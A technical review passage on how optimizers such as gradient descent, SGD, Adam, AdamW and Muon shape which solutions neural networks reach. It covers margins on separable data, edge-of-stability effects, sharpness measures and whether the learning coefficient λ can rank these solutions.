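### Small batches

SGD reaches the same L2 limit as gradient descent at any batch size, but Adam's limit can change with batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studied Adam with one example per step, again without a stability constant. Full-batch Adam moves every weight by the same amount because √v matches the size of the total gradient. This no longer holds with one example per step, because v then averages the squared gradients of separate examples. Those gradients may partly cancel in the total, but their squares do not.

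On datasets constructed so that all the entries of an example have the same absolute value, such as (2, 2, 2, −2), Adam's division treats every weight alike. Adam then converges to the maximum L2 margin if the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays suitably, while full-batch Adam converges to the maximum L∞ margin on the same data. For general data, a simplified version of Adam with β₂ close to 1 maximizes a margin whose norm depends on the data. Signum, which uses only the sign of each entry of the momentum, converges to the maximum L∞ margin at any batch size if its momentum coefficient is close enough to 1.

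Without momentum, sign descent on small batches may fail to separate the data. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, give an example with two inputs from different classes, (1, −ε) and (ε, −1). Both have a positive first entry and a negative second entry, so if training starts from zero weights and uses one example at a time, the weights stay on a single line, and no classifier on that line gets both examples right. Momentum fixes this by averaging over batches, and with enough momentum the method gets close to the maximum margin for its norm. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient with an occasional full gradient, recovers the full-batch limit exactly.

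So identifying the limit requires knowing the batch size, the momentum, the stability constant and sometimes the data, as well as the optimizer's name.

### From linear models to networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c, as it does in a ReLU network without biases. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss, as in a linear model. Lyu and Li (2019) extended the L2 result to homogeneous networks, but with a weaker conclusion. Any limiting direction of gradient descent is a stationary point of the margin problem, according to the description in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026). Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, but other directions may have larger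 margins. Different starting weights can therefore lead to different solutions under the same optimizer.

Gronich and Vardi similarly prove that Adam without a stability constant favors the L∞ margin and that exact Muon favors a margin based on the largest spectral norm of any layer. They assume infinitely small steps, a suitably decaying learning rate, and weights that converge in direction to a solution with a positive margin. The network must also be smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU but allows squared ReLU.

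These margins concern the weights, and Soudry and colleagues note that it's unclear how a preference for certain weights translates into a preference for certain functions, except in special cases such as deep linear networks.

### Large learning rates

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability*, prove that gradient descent on linear logistic regression converges to the maximum L2-margin direction at any constant learning rate, however large, even if the loss oscillates along the way. They assume that the data are separable and that the support vectors span the whole dataset. They split the weight vector into a part along the maximum-margin direction, which grows without bound, and a perpendicular part, which converges to a fixed vector.

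With the exponential loss, gradient descent can diverge at a large learning rate. The slope of e^(−z) grows without bound in absolute value as z becomes more negative, so one overshoot can cause a larger one. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value, which limits the correction a misclassified example can cause.

In this model, the stability threshold rules out some short weight vectors but no limiting separating direction. As the weights grow along any separating direction, the scores grow and the sharpness falls toward zero, so it eventually drops below the threshold.

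Training behaves similarly in a small nonlinear example, though it can also fail. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026), Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues trained a network with two ReLU neurons on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, where only 0 has a negative label. No single threshold on the input separates these classes, but the network can. Any constant learning rate leads to the same decision boundary, |x| = ½, if the run stays in the region of weight space that contains every perfect classifier. If a step lands where both neurons output zero on all three inputs, the run is trapped, and its total loss can't fall below about 1.91. The learning rate can therefore determine whether the network learns the task, but not which boundary it learns if it succeeds.

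*Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) analyzes SGD on linear classifiers and two-layer networks. Training can alternate between oscillation at the edge of stability and stable progress, and it returns to stability within a fixed number of steps. The paper's guarantee is about the lowest loss reached during the run and doesn't identify a limiting direction.

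When no straight boundary separates the classes, logistic regression has a unique finite minimum. Gradient descent converges to it from nearby if the learning rate is below 2/S, where S is the sharpness at the minimum. But Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, show that it may not converge from farther away. With one weight, gradient descent converges from any starting point if the learning rate is below 1/S, but for every rate between 1/S and 2/S there is a dataset on which it can cycle forever. With more weights, it can cycle even below 1/S. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) attributes such cycles to very large inputs that act as outliers. Optimizer settings can therefore prevent convergence here, but they can't change which minimum gradient descent converges to, because there is only one.

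### Can the learning coefficient rank these solutions?

The learning coefficient λ is defined around a minimum. Watanabe's theory assumes that the weights lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set, where a continuous loss always has a minimum. The training loss on separable data has no minimum when the weights are unbounded. In the example with the input (2, 1), the loss is below a small ε where 2w₁ + w₂ exceeds about log(1/ε). This region is a half-plane with infinite area for every ε, so the area doesn't shrink as ε does, and there is no exponent to measure. λ therefore doesn't rank the directions that gradient descent and Adam reach, and the difference between them can't count as the optimizer overriding a ranking by λ.

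One could compare the separating directions by volume without using λ. If all directions that classify (2, 1) correctly are equally likely, the probability that one gives (1, −1.5) a positive score is about 54%. Volume therefore makes either sign almost equally likely, whereas each optimizer fully determines the sign. However, this input was chosen to make the optimizers disagree.

Limiting the size of the weights restores a minimum, but its direction depends on the shape of the limit. If w must lie in a disc around the origin, the loss is lowest at the edge in the direction (2, 1). If w must lie in a square, the loss is lowest at the corner in the direction (1, 1). For the same loss function, the area of near-optimal settings gives λ = 3/2 in the disc and λ = 2 in the square. Choosing between these shapes amounts to choosing between the L2 and L∞ norms. Limiting the weights therefore makes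 λ well defined but doesn't explain why one norm should matter more than the other.

Label noise can restore a minimum in the population loss, which Watanabe's ranking uses. Suppose the input is always (2, 1) and its label is positive 90% of the time. The population loss is then lowest at every point on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = log 9, and all these minima have λ = 1/2. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on this loss stops at about (0.88, 0.44), and Adam with a decaying learning rate stops at about (0.73, 0.73). The two solutions still classify (1, −1.5) differently, but their losses and ranks are now equal, so the optimizer selects between tied solutions.

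If a large network fits the noisy labels in its training sample, the training loss still has no minimum, and the weights keep growing past any finite minimum of the population loss. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss on new data must eventually grow like log t if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies any of that data. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. So λ may be well defined at a minimum of the population loss, but the weights don't stay there. This problem doesn't arise for a linear model with too many noisy examples to fit, because its training loss has a finite minimum.

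Early stopping gives finite weights, but the gradient at those weights isn't zero. About half of any small ball around such a point has a lower loss, so the volume in the definition of λ doesn't shrink to zero with the tolerance. The formula would give λ = 0 at every such point, so λ couldn't be used to rank them. The weights at early stopping also still depend on the starting weights and on Adam's slow change from one margin to another.

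Weight decay can remove the problem completely in a linear model. Adding a penalty of ½c‖w‖² gives the loss a single finite minimum, and every optimizer that converges to it learns the same classifier. With c = 0.5, the minimum in the example is at about (0.65, 0.33). In a network, the penalized loss can still have several minima, but λ is defined at each of them, so its values can be compared.

AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step and doesn't minimize this penalized loss. Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li (2024) that AdamW's limit points are stationary points of the original loss subject to a bound on the L∞ norm of the weights. With the same strength of 0.5 and no stability constant, AdamW moves toward (2, 2) in the example and classifies (1, −1.5) as negative, while gradient descent with weight decay classifies it as positive. AdamW's end point is finite but isn't a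 minimum of the original or the penalized loss, so λ at a minimum of either doesn't describe it.

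## Experiments that change only the learning rate

A larger learning rate makes training settle where the loss curves less. The resulting network may respond differently to new inputs than one trained with a smaller rate, or it may compute the same function. For example, every minimum of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² gives the same function because w₁w₂ = 1 at all of them. An experiment has to compare the networks' outputs to distinguish these cases, and rule out other explanations for any difference.

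A fair comparison matches training time, measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so that runs with small learning rates aren't at a disadvantage. It also matches the loss, because two networks with different losses can't be computing the same function. It's often impossible to match both, because the loss falls more slowly per unit of time at the edge of stability than under gradient flow. Any effect of the learning rate should also appear across several random seeds, since networks with different random starting weights differ even when trained at the same learning rate.

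### A bias learned only at large learning rates

Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning threshold neurons via the edge of stability*, trained a small network on inputs made of d = 200 numbers. One of the numbers, chosen at random, contains a signal of 3 or −3, and the label is the signal's sign. All 200 numbers also contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. The network has only three weights, a₊, a₋ and a bias b that starts at zero:

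f(x) = a₊ Σ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a₋ Σ ReLU(−xᵢ + b).

If b = 0 and a₋ = −a₊, the network adds up the 200 numbers, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 14, so the sum's sign is right only about 58% of the time. If b = −1, the network ignores every number between −1 and 1. This removes more noise than signal and raises the accuracy to about 64%. Ahn and colleagues call a unit with such a cutoff a threshold neuron.

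One experiment used full-batch gradient descent at many learning rates, each for the same total time. The bias stayed near zero below a critical learning rate. Above that rate, it became negative and test accuracy rose.

The critical learning rate comes from an approximation that holds early in training. Let A = d(a₊ + a₋), and let g(b) be the average of ReLU(z + b) over the noise z. The loss then depends only on the product A·g(b), and it is lowest at A = 0 for any b. Near A = 0, each step multiplies A by 1 − ½ηd²g(b)². At b = 0, g(b)² is 1/(2π), so A oscillates with growing amplitude if η exceeds 8π/d², which is about 0.00063 here. Whether A is positive or negative, lowering b brings the product closer to zero, so the oscillation pushes b down until A can settle. At η = 0.0025, b has to fall to about −0.49 before that happens.

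This is the same feedback that lowers the curvature at the edge of stability. In many toy models it changes only the weights, but here it changes b, which affects the function.

Ahn and colleagues prove that in the approximate model the bias stays close to zero below the critical learning rate, however long training lasts. All the minima of that model have the same loss and λ = 1/2, so the learning rate affects which of these equal-loss solutions training reaches. The real network's solutions may differ in loss, because a useful cutoff makes a lower loss possible. The experiment matched runs by training time but not by loss, so a run with a small learning rate might still learn the cutoff later.

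### Which examples the network fits

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and mean squared error. When the sharpness reached the threshold of 200, they split the run in two. In one branch they kept the learning rate at 0.01, and training stayed at the edge of stability. In the other they halved the learning rate, which raised the threshold to 400 and let the sharpness grow again. They compared the branches at equal training time, with five seeds, and tracked four groups of 50 images.

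| Group | How it was made | Share of squared gradient along the steepest direction | Branch in which its loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-outliers | typical images pushed far away from the other class | 0.68 | staying at the edge |
| Output-outliers | typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | staying at the edge |
| Boundary points | images whose nearest neighbors are split between the classes | 0.09 | leaving the edge |
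| Inliers | typical images with the right label | 0.02 | leaving the edge |

The central flow may explain why the groups differ. At the edge, the average position of the weights moves along −∇L − (α/β)∇S, where the second term keeps the sharpness S from rising. That term changes a group's loss ℓ at the rate −(α/β)∇ℓ·∇S, so a group benefits if the changes that reduce sharpness also reduce its loss. The same term raises the loss on the whole training set at the rate α²/β, so if one group gains, others must progress more slowly.

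Two further experiments support this explanation. Kwag and colleagues shifted the input-outliers the same distance in random directions, so that their gradients no longer added up along one direction, and most of the advantage disappeared. When they used cross-entropy, the input-outliers' gradients shrank as the network became confident about them. The advantage then moved to the mislabeled images, whose gradients stayed large.

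Kwag and colleagues plot how the loss gaps develop over time but don't give a single figure for their size. Several results suggest that the effect is limited. When they split the run well after sharpness had leveled off, the branches ended up similar. On small ImageNet pictures, input-outliers benefited from staying at the edge with two or three classes, but with five or ten classes every group did better after leaving it. The input-outliers are also artificial, with some pixel values outside the valid range. Among natural images, distance from the class average had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with alignment to the steepest direction.

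The learning rate thus changes which examples the network fits at a given time, but it is less certain whether this effect lasts. In one test with a single seed, staying at the edge made the network more robust to small adversarial changes in ambiguous test images when boundary points dominated the steepest direction, and less robust when input-outliers did.

### Removing the steepest directions

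At the edge of stability, most of each gradient points along the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found the same pattern under SGD and suggested that learning may happen mostly in those directions.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by deleting part of each update. They trained a fully connected network on digits, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a Transformer on movie reviews. They began deleting once the gradient was concentrated in the k steepest directions, where k is the number of classes, and recomputed those directions at every step. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of the update along those directions, but fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD when they kept only the small remainder. The convolutional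 network had reached only about 53% training accuracy when the deletions began, so the effect isn't limited to the end of training.

Their two-weight example, L = ½(1000x² + y²), shows how a large part of the gradient can do little to lower the loss. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so almost all of it points along x. But moving x to zero would lower the loss by only 0.05, while moving y to zero would lower it by 0.125. SGD's noise keeps pushing x away from zero, which produces a large gradient each time, but correcting x makes no lasting progress.

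Full-batch training has no sampling noise, so at the edge of stability the large component in the steep directions comes from the oscillation. Song and colleagues repeated the test in this setting, training on digits with a learning rate of 0.1. Removing that component again left the loss falling about as fast as before, but the sharpness rose past the stability threshold of 20. This is strong evidence that the oscillation mainly limits curvature and isn't needed to lower the average training loss.

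Later experiments gave similar results. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same pattern when several machines trained copies of a network and periodically averaged the copies. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the steep part of the update mostly affected stability, and scaling the rest mostly affected speed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the steep part from the beginning of training. The resulting networks often matched or exceeded SGD's test accuracy, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates, as one would expect if the steep part had been limiting curvature.

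These results are compatible with the uneven effects across groups of images, because Song and colleagues compared average loss and accuracy, which can stay the same while a network improves on some examples and gets worse on others. They also found that SGD without the steep part reached similar test accuracy on the full digit dataset, but they call this result preliminary, and two networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

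### When training gets too flat

In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest learning rates at which gradient descent still converges. At each step, their method doubles or halves the rate until it is close to the largest one that keeps the loss under a limit. The limit lets the loss rise temporarily, so training oscillates from the start.

In many runs on image classifiers trained with mean squared error, the sharpness fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes. This is the lowest possible value for a network whose last layer has biases. The loss is the average of K squared errors, so its second derivative with respect to each of those biases is always 2/K, and the sharpness, which is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, can't be smaller than that.

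Runs that reached this minimum within about 100 steps classified no better than random guessing. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the neurons had outputs close to zero, and the gradients for the hidden layers had almost vanished. Only the last layer's biases were still learning. These points are saddles, where the loss curves downward in some directions, so training had stalled before finding a flat solution.

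Galli and colleagues then kept the learning rate η below K, which kept 2/η above 2/K and so allowed slightly higher sharpness. Runs that had failed now reached low training loss and better test accuracy. Galli and colleagues conclude that flatter isn't always better, but note that the runs they compare don't have the same training loss. The experiment therefore shows that extreme flatness can accompany failed training, but doesn't show whether flatness helps among networks that fit the data equally well.

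### Does sharpness predict generalization?

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, found that larger learning rates reduced sharpness at every batch size but sometimes did not improve generalization when batches were large. Raising the batch size and learning rate together changed the sharpness without affecting generalization.

Such failures may occur because ordinary sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. Adaptive sharpness avoids this dependence by changing each weight in proportion to its size. For the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², adaptive sharpness equals 2 at every minimum.

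In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested whether this correction was enough. They used a rank correlation that equals 1 if sharper models always have higher test error and 0 if there is no relation. Among 56 image Transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Among 50 BERT language models fine-tuned with different random seeds, it was never above 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

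They also trained 200 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error, which comes closer to matching the loss. Among ResNets whose training images had been modified in the same way, sharper ones did worse. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the sharpness measure corrected for the scale of the outputs.

Larger learning rates did produce flatter networks, as measured by adaptive sharpness. This can create a misleading correlation between flatness and generalization, because a larger learning rate may help or hurt generalization for some other reason. For example, larger rates hurt CLIP image models that were fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on sketches and other unusual pictures, so flatter networks appeared to generalize worse.

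The best measure also depends on the data. In a simple regression model that Andriushchenko and colleagues analyzed, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and another equals the largest absolute value. The sum is a good guide if most of the true coefficients are zero, but the largest value is better if few are.

Later measures have done better in the papers that propose them. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly a layer's curvature is spread across directions. Rescaling the layer multiplies all its curvatures by the same factor, which leaves the unevenness unchanged. They report a strong and consistent correlation between this measure and generalization. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that another scale-corrected measure tracks generalization across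 learning rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where ordinary sharpness doesn't. However, the practical estimate of that measure isn't perfectly independent of scaling.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that flatness causes good generalization. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proves that flatness guarantees generalization in some two-layer ReLU networks, but that in others some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) gives synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalize perfectly.

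The weak record of sharpness doesn't count directly against the geometric account, which ranks solutions by λ and not by sharpness.

### Differences in function and differences in weights

| Experiment | What was matched | What the learning rate or update changed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold neurons | training time | the function: whether the network ignores small inputs |
| Staying at or leaving the edge | starting weights and training time, over five seeds | the function, at least temporarily: which examples the network fits |
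| Removing the steepest directions at the edge | starting weights and number of steps, with similar loss | the sharpness; functions not compared |
| Very large learning rates in *Flatland* | network and data | the function, because some runs failed to learn |

The learning rate can therefore change the function a network learns, not only the curvature of the loss where training ends. But the clear changes in function, like the differences in the Wide ResNet's accuracy, come from experiments that didn't compare networks at the same loss. Removing the steepest directions kept the loss similar, but its clearest effect was on sharpness. None of these experiments measured λ in the trained networks, so they can't show that a learning rate made training override the geometric ranking.

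## Experiments that change the optimizer

Gradient descent, Adam and Muon turn the same gradient into different steps, so switching between them can change the solution even when each is well tuned. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experimental evidence against the widely held view that SGD generalizes better than Adam on images. It cites *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson and colleagues, 2017) as a source for that view.

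These comparisons are sensitive to tuning. If researchers try many learning rates for one optimizer and only one for the other, the difference in results may come from the unequal tuning. A fair comparison tunes each optimizer separately. It also has to match the loss to be relevant to the geometric ranking.

### Straight and bent boundaries

Vasudeva and colleagues began with a classification task simple enough to analyze. The negative class is one round cluster of points, and the positive class is two round clusters. In one version, the negative cluster is centered at (−0.375, 0) and the positive ones at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The most accurate boundary is bent and runs close to x₁ = −|x₂|/2, so a good classifier has to use both coordinates.

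The experiment used a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which either adds to the output or subtracts from it. Under gradient descent, every neuron's weights came to point along the first axis, so the boundary was the straight line x₁ = 0. Under Adam, the adding neurons split between the diagonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the subtracting neurons pointed along (−1, 0). In the limit that the theory describes, a network with these directions has the boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, which bends the same way as the best boundary.

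The cause is the relative size of the two entries in each step. Suppose an adding neuron's weights point 10° above the first axis. The neuron responds to nearly all of both positive clusters, and their contributions to the gradient along x₂ almost cancel. With a cluster spread of 0.1, the formula for the average gradient gives a second entry about 3% as large as the first. Gradient descent moves the weights in that proportion, so the neuron turns toward the first axis. Adam without its running averages is sign descent, which moves both weights by the same amount, so the neuron turns toward the diagonal. For a subtracting neuron, the second entry of the step always points back toward zero. Sign descent then overshoots on alternate steps, and the movement averages out.

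The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss, fixed output weights and sign descent instead of full Adam. With 5,000 examples, cross-entropy and ordinary Adam, the boundaries had similar shapes, and Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher at comparable training loss. Training on batches of 50 made Adam's boundary less bent.

The margin theorems for networks can't explain this difference. Vasudeva and colleagues note that in a separable version of the task, the straight and bent boundaries both satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum L2 margin and for a maximum L∞ margin. The geometric ranking by free energy could place either boundary first, depending on the number of examples, because the bent boundary is more complicated but also more accurate.

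### Features that are easy but unreliable

Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on seven tasks that each contain a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere else. Worst-group accuracy is a network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature.

| Task | Spurious feature | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | color of a small patch | accuracy with the colors swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
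| Cars and trucks | digit shown above the vehicle | worst group, last layer refitted | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Strings of 50 bits | one bit | test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Landbirds and waterbirds | background | worst group | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Hair color in portraits | gender | worst group | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Relation between two sentences | negation words | worst group | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| Toxic comments | mentions of demographic groups | worst group | 43.7% | 69.6% |

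The last four rows are weak evidence. On each of these datasets, the researchers tried two learning rates for Adam but only one for SGD. The differences on birds and portraits are also within the error bars.

The bit strings give the best evidence, because the researchers searched learning rates for both optimizers and compared the networks at similar training loss. The label depends on eight bits in a complicated way, and a ninth bit agrees with it 90% of the time. To see what the hidden layers had learned, the researchers refitted the last layer to predict the eight-bit rule. The correlation with the correct answer was 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD. Networks trained with either optimizer picked up the ninth bit early, but those trained with Adam later lost most of it. But the gap depends on the starting weights. With three other ways of choosing them, SGD's accuracy was between 95.0% and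 96.1%, and Adam's was between 97.3% and 98.1%.

Refitting made a large difference for the vehicles. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam, so both networks mostly followed the digit when it conflicted with the vehicle. The Adam-trained network's hidden layers contained more information about the vehicle than the network used in its predictions.

### Muon and stepwise learning

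Muon takes equal-sized steps along every direction present in the gradient matrix. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines how this affects the order of learning. Its theory covers linear networks trained with spectral gradient descent, which is Muon without momentum and with an exact factorization.

A two-layer network of this kind learns a matrix, which one can split into components of different strengths. Take a component of strength s, and suppose both layers start with the same small weight a along it. The loss for this component is ½(s − a²)², and under gradient flow the learned strength p = a² obeys

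dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

A small p grows at a rate proportional to both p and s, so weak components take much longer to appear. Spectral descent increases a at a constant rate until a² reaches s. The table gives the time needed to learn half of each component when a² starts at 10⁻⁶. (Time means something different for the two methods, so only the order within a row matters.)

| | Component of strength 4 | Component of strength 1 |
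|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Spectral descent | 1.4 | 0.7 |

At time 3, gradient flow has learned the strong component almost perfectly and less than 0.1% of the weak one. It's then close to a saddle, where the gradient is nearly zero but the loss can still fall, and it stays there until the weak component has grown. Gradient descent therefore passes through a series of increasingly complex functions. Spectral descent is faster because it avoids the saddle, but it learns both components together and never passes through the simpler function. Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified form of attention, the mechanism Transformers use to relate different parts of their input. Gradient flow learns the attention heads one after another, while spectral descent learns them all at once.

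One experiment tested whether the simpler intermediate functions matter, using a task with shared structure. A linear network received one of four numbers from one of seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers, and had to produce the matching vector at one of seven outputs. All routes passed through the same hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. The network gave the correct vectors for all 49 pairings when trained with SGD, but with spectral descent it fitted the 14 training pairings and failed on most of the others.

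Both networks reached essentially zero training loss, so the comparison meets the first condition for an override, equal loss. The hidden layer had a rank of about 4 under SGD and a much higher effective rank under spectral descent. In linear networks, a lower-rank solution usually leaves more ways to move the weights without changing the loss, so it tends to have a lower λ. If that is true here, SGD reached the solution that ranks higher by λ, and spectral descent overrode that ranking. Dragutinović and colleagues did not measure λ at either solution, so this is only a candidate for an override.

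Their experiment with a small Transformer is less robust. The model had to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed skips, such as 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 for a skip of 3. It trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled the unseen skip of −2 nearly as well as a skip of 2, but it failed to do so with Muon, Adam or AdamW. SGD also failed when the researchers switched from mean squared error to cross-entropy, normalized the signals between layers, or added the feedforward layers that most Transformers have. The advantage of SGD in this task therefore depends on a design that few practical models share.

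They also added a spurious feature to images of handwritten digits, a bright pixel whose position identified the digit. After choosing the best learning rate for each optimizer, they varied the pixel's brightness and tested the networks on digits without it. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was dim, but a lower one when it was bright. This fits the theory, since SGD learns the stronger feature first and a dim pixel is weaker than the digit. Adam also did worse than SGD in some of these tests, so the advantage that Vasudeva and colleagues found for Adam may hold mainly when the spurious feature is strong as well as simple.

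### Two ways to be flat

If the labels contain fresh random noise at every step, the weights keep moving after training reaches a minimum, drifting along the set of minimizers over about 1/η² steps. Earlier work had shown that under SGD this drift reduces tr(H), the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) derive the corresponding quantity for Adam, tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)), which is the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries. They prove that Adam's drift can stop only where this sum is stationary along the set of minimizers.

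The square root comes from Adam's division. With label noise, the variance of the gradient noise on weight i is proportional to the diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ. Near a minimum the gradient is almost all noise, so Adam's running average vᵢ approaches a multiple of Hᵢᵢ, and Adam divides that weight's steps by a multiple of √Hᵢᵢ. SGD's drift follows −Σ∇Hᵢᵢ. For Adam, each term in this sum acquires the extra divisor, and

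∇Hᵢᵢ / √Hᵢᵢ = 2∇√Hᵢᵢ.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loss that has two weights, x and y, and a tilted ellipse of minimizers. With one choice of its constants, the loss is

L = ½(h − 1 − δ)², where h = (x + y)²/8 + (y − x)²/2,

and δ is 0.5 or −0.5 at random. The minimizers of the average loss are the points with h = 1.

| Point on the ellipse | tr(H) | tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)) |
|---|---|---|
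| (1.41, 1.41) | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| (0.95, 1.58) | 1.60 | 1.26 |

The first point, at a tip of the ellipse, has the lowest tr(H) of any minimizer. The second has the lowest sum of square roots, because the loss there doesn't curve along x. In the simulation, SGD moved to the tip, and Adam moved to a point closer to one of the axes.

On some problems, Adam's measure leads to a better solution. Li and colleagues used both optimizers to recover a list of 10,000 coefficients, of which only 50 were nonzero. The model wrote each coefficient as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², where uᵢ and vᵢ are its weights. For this model, minimizing tr(H) amounts to minimizing Σ|wᵢ|, while minimizing Adam's measure amounts to minimizing Σ√|wᵢ|. The coefficient pairs (1, 0) and (½, ½) both have a sum of 1 under SGD's measure, but under Adam's their sums are 1 and 1.41. Adam's measure therefore favors solutions with a few large coefficients.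 Adam's test loss dropped suddenly toward zero at about 420 training examples, whereas SGD's fell gradually as the number of examples grew. A modified Adam whose division was much weaker than the usual division by a square root showed the same sudden drop, which suggests that the division is responsible.

The advantage reversed when the task was to recover a low-rank matrix. Earlier theory had shown that a low tr(H) favors low rank in this problem, so the researchers predicted that Adam would end with a lower value of its own measure but a higher tr(H) and a worse test loss. The experiments confirmed all three predictions, at similar training error.

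These results fit the geometric ranking more easily than they might seem to. The theorem assumes that the minimizers form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has the same rank, m, everywhere. On such a surface λ is m/2 at every point, so the geometric ranking places all the solutions that the theorem compares equally. In the ellipse, λ is 1/2 everywhere, and SGD and Adam differ predictably in which of the equally ranked solutions they reach. The sparse coefficients are harder to reconcile with the ranking, because the rank of the Hessian drops where most of the weights are zero, and the theorem's assumption fails.

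The theorem also applies only near the set of minimizers and with a small learning rate. It requires β₂ to be so close to 1 that Adam's running average changes as slowly as the drift. It excludes weight decay, so it doesn't cover AdamW.

### Equal error with different predictions

Optimizers that use curvature explicitly might differ from SGD even more. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS. L-BFGS estimates the inverse of the Hessian from recent steps and gradients and uses it to choose a direction. Their version then searched along that direction for the best step size. They trained four kinds of network on handwritten digits from 75 random starts per optimizer and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss.

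L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss than SGD, but it overfitted in three of the four networks. When the researchers stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two optimizers performed similarly on new images. L-BFGS solutions had larger weights and lay farther apart than SGD solutions. In every network except the autoencoder, which reconstructs images instead of classifying them, the lowest-loss paths the researchers found between L-BFGS solutions also reached a higher loss than those between SGD solutions.

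But this comparison changed the gradient noise as well as the update rule, because SGD used batches of 64 images and L-BFGS used the full dataset. The distance between the solutions also depended partly on how long training lasted. With early stopping, the two groups of weights nearly overlapped for the fully connected and convolutional networks, though they stayed apart for the other two. Some of the optimizer's apparent effect therefore came from fitting the training data more closely.

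*Same Error, Different Function* matches performance more closely and compares predictions directly. It trains networks to forecast the next day's volatility, or size of price movements, for stocks in the S&P 500. The researchers combined four network architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination. On 564,795 held-out observations, 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations had statistically indistinguishable errors. The problem is noisy enough that a simple linear model did slightly better than every network.

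The researchers then trained all twelve combinations of architecture and optimizer from three shared sets of starting weights, with the data in the same order. Each of the four architectures had three pairs of optimizers to compare. In eleven of these twelve comparisons, switching the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer with a new random seed. The exception was Adam against Muon in the Transformer. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

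The recurrent networks trained with Adam relied more on recent days, while those trained with Muon gave more weight to a band of days further back. In portfolios chosen using the forecasts, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% at comparable risk-adjusted returns.

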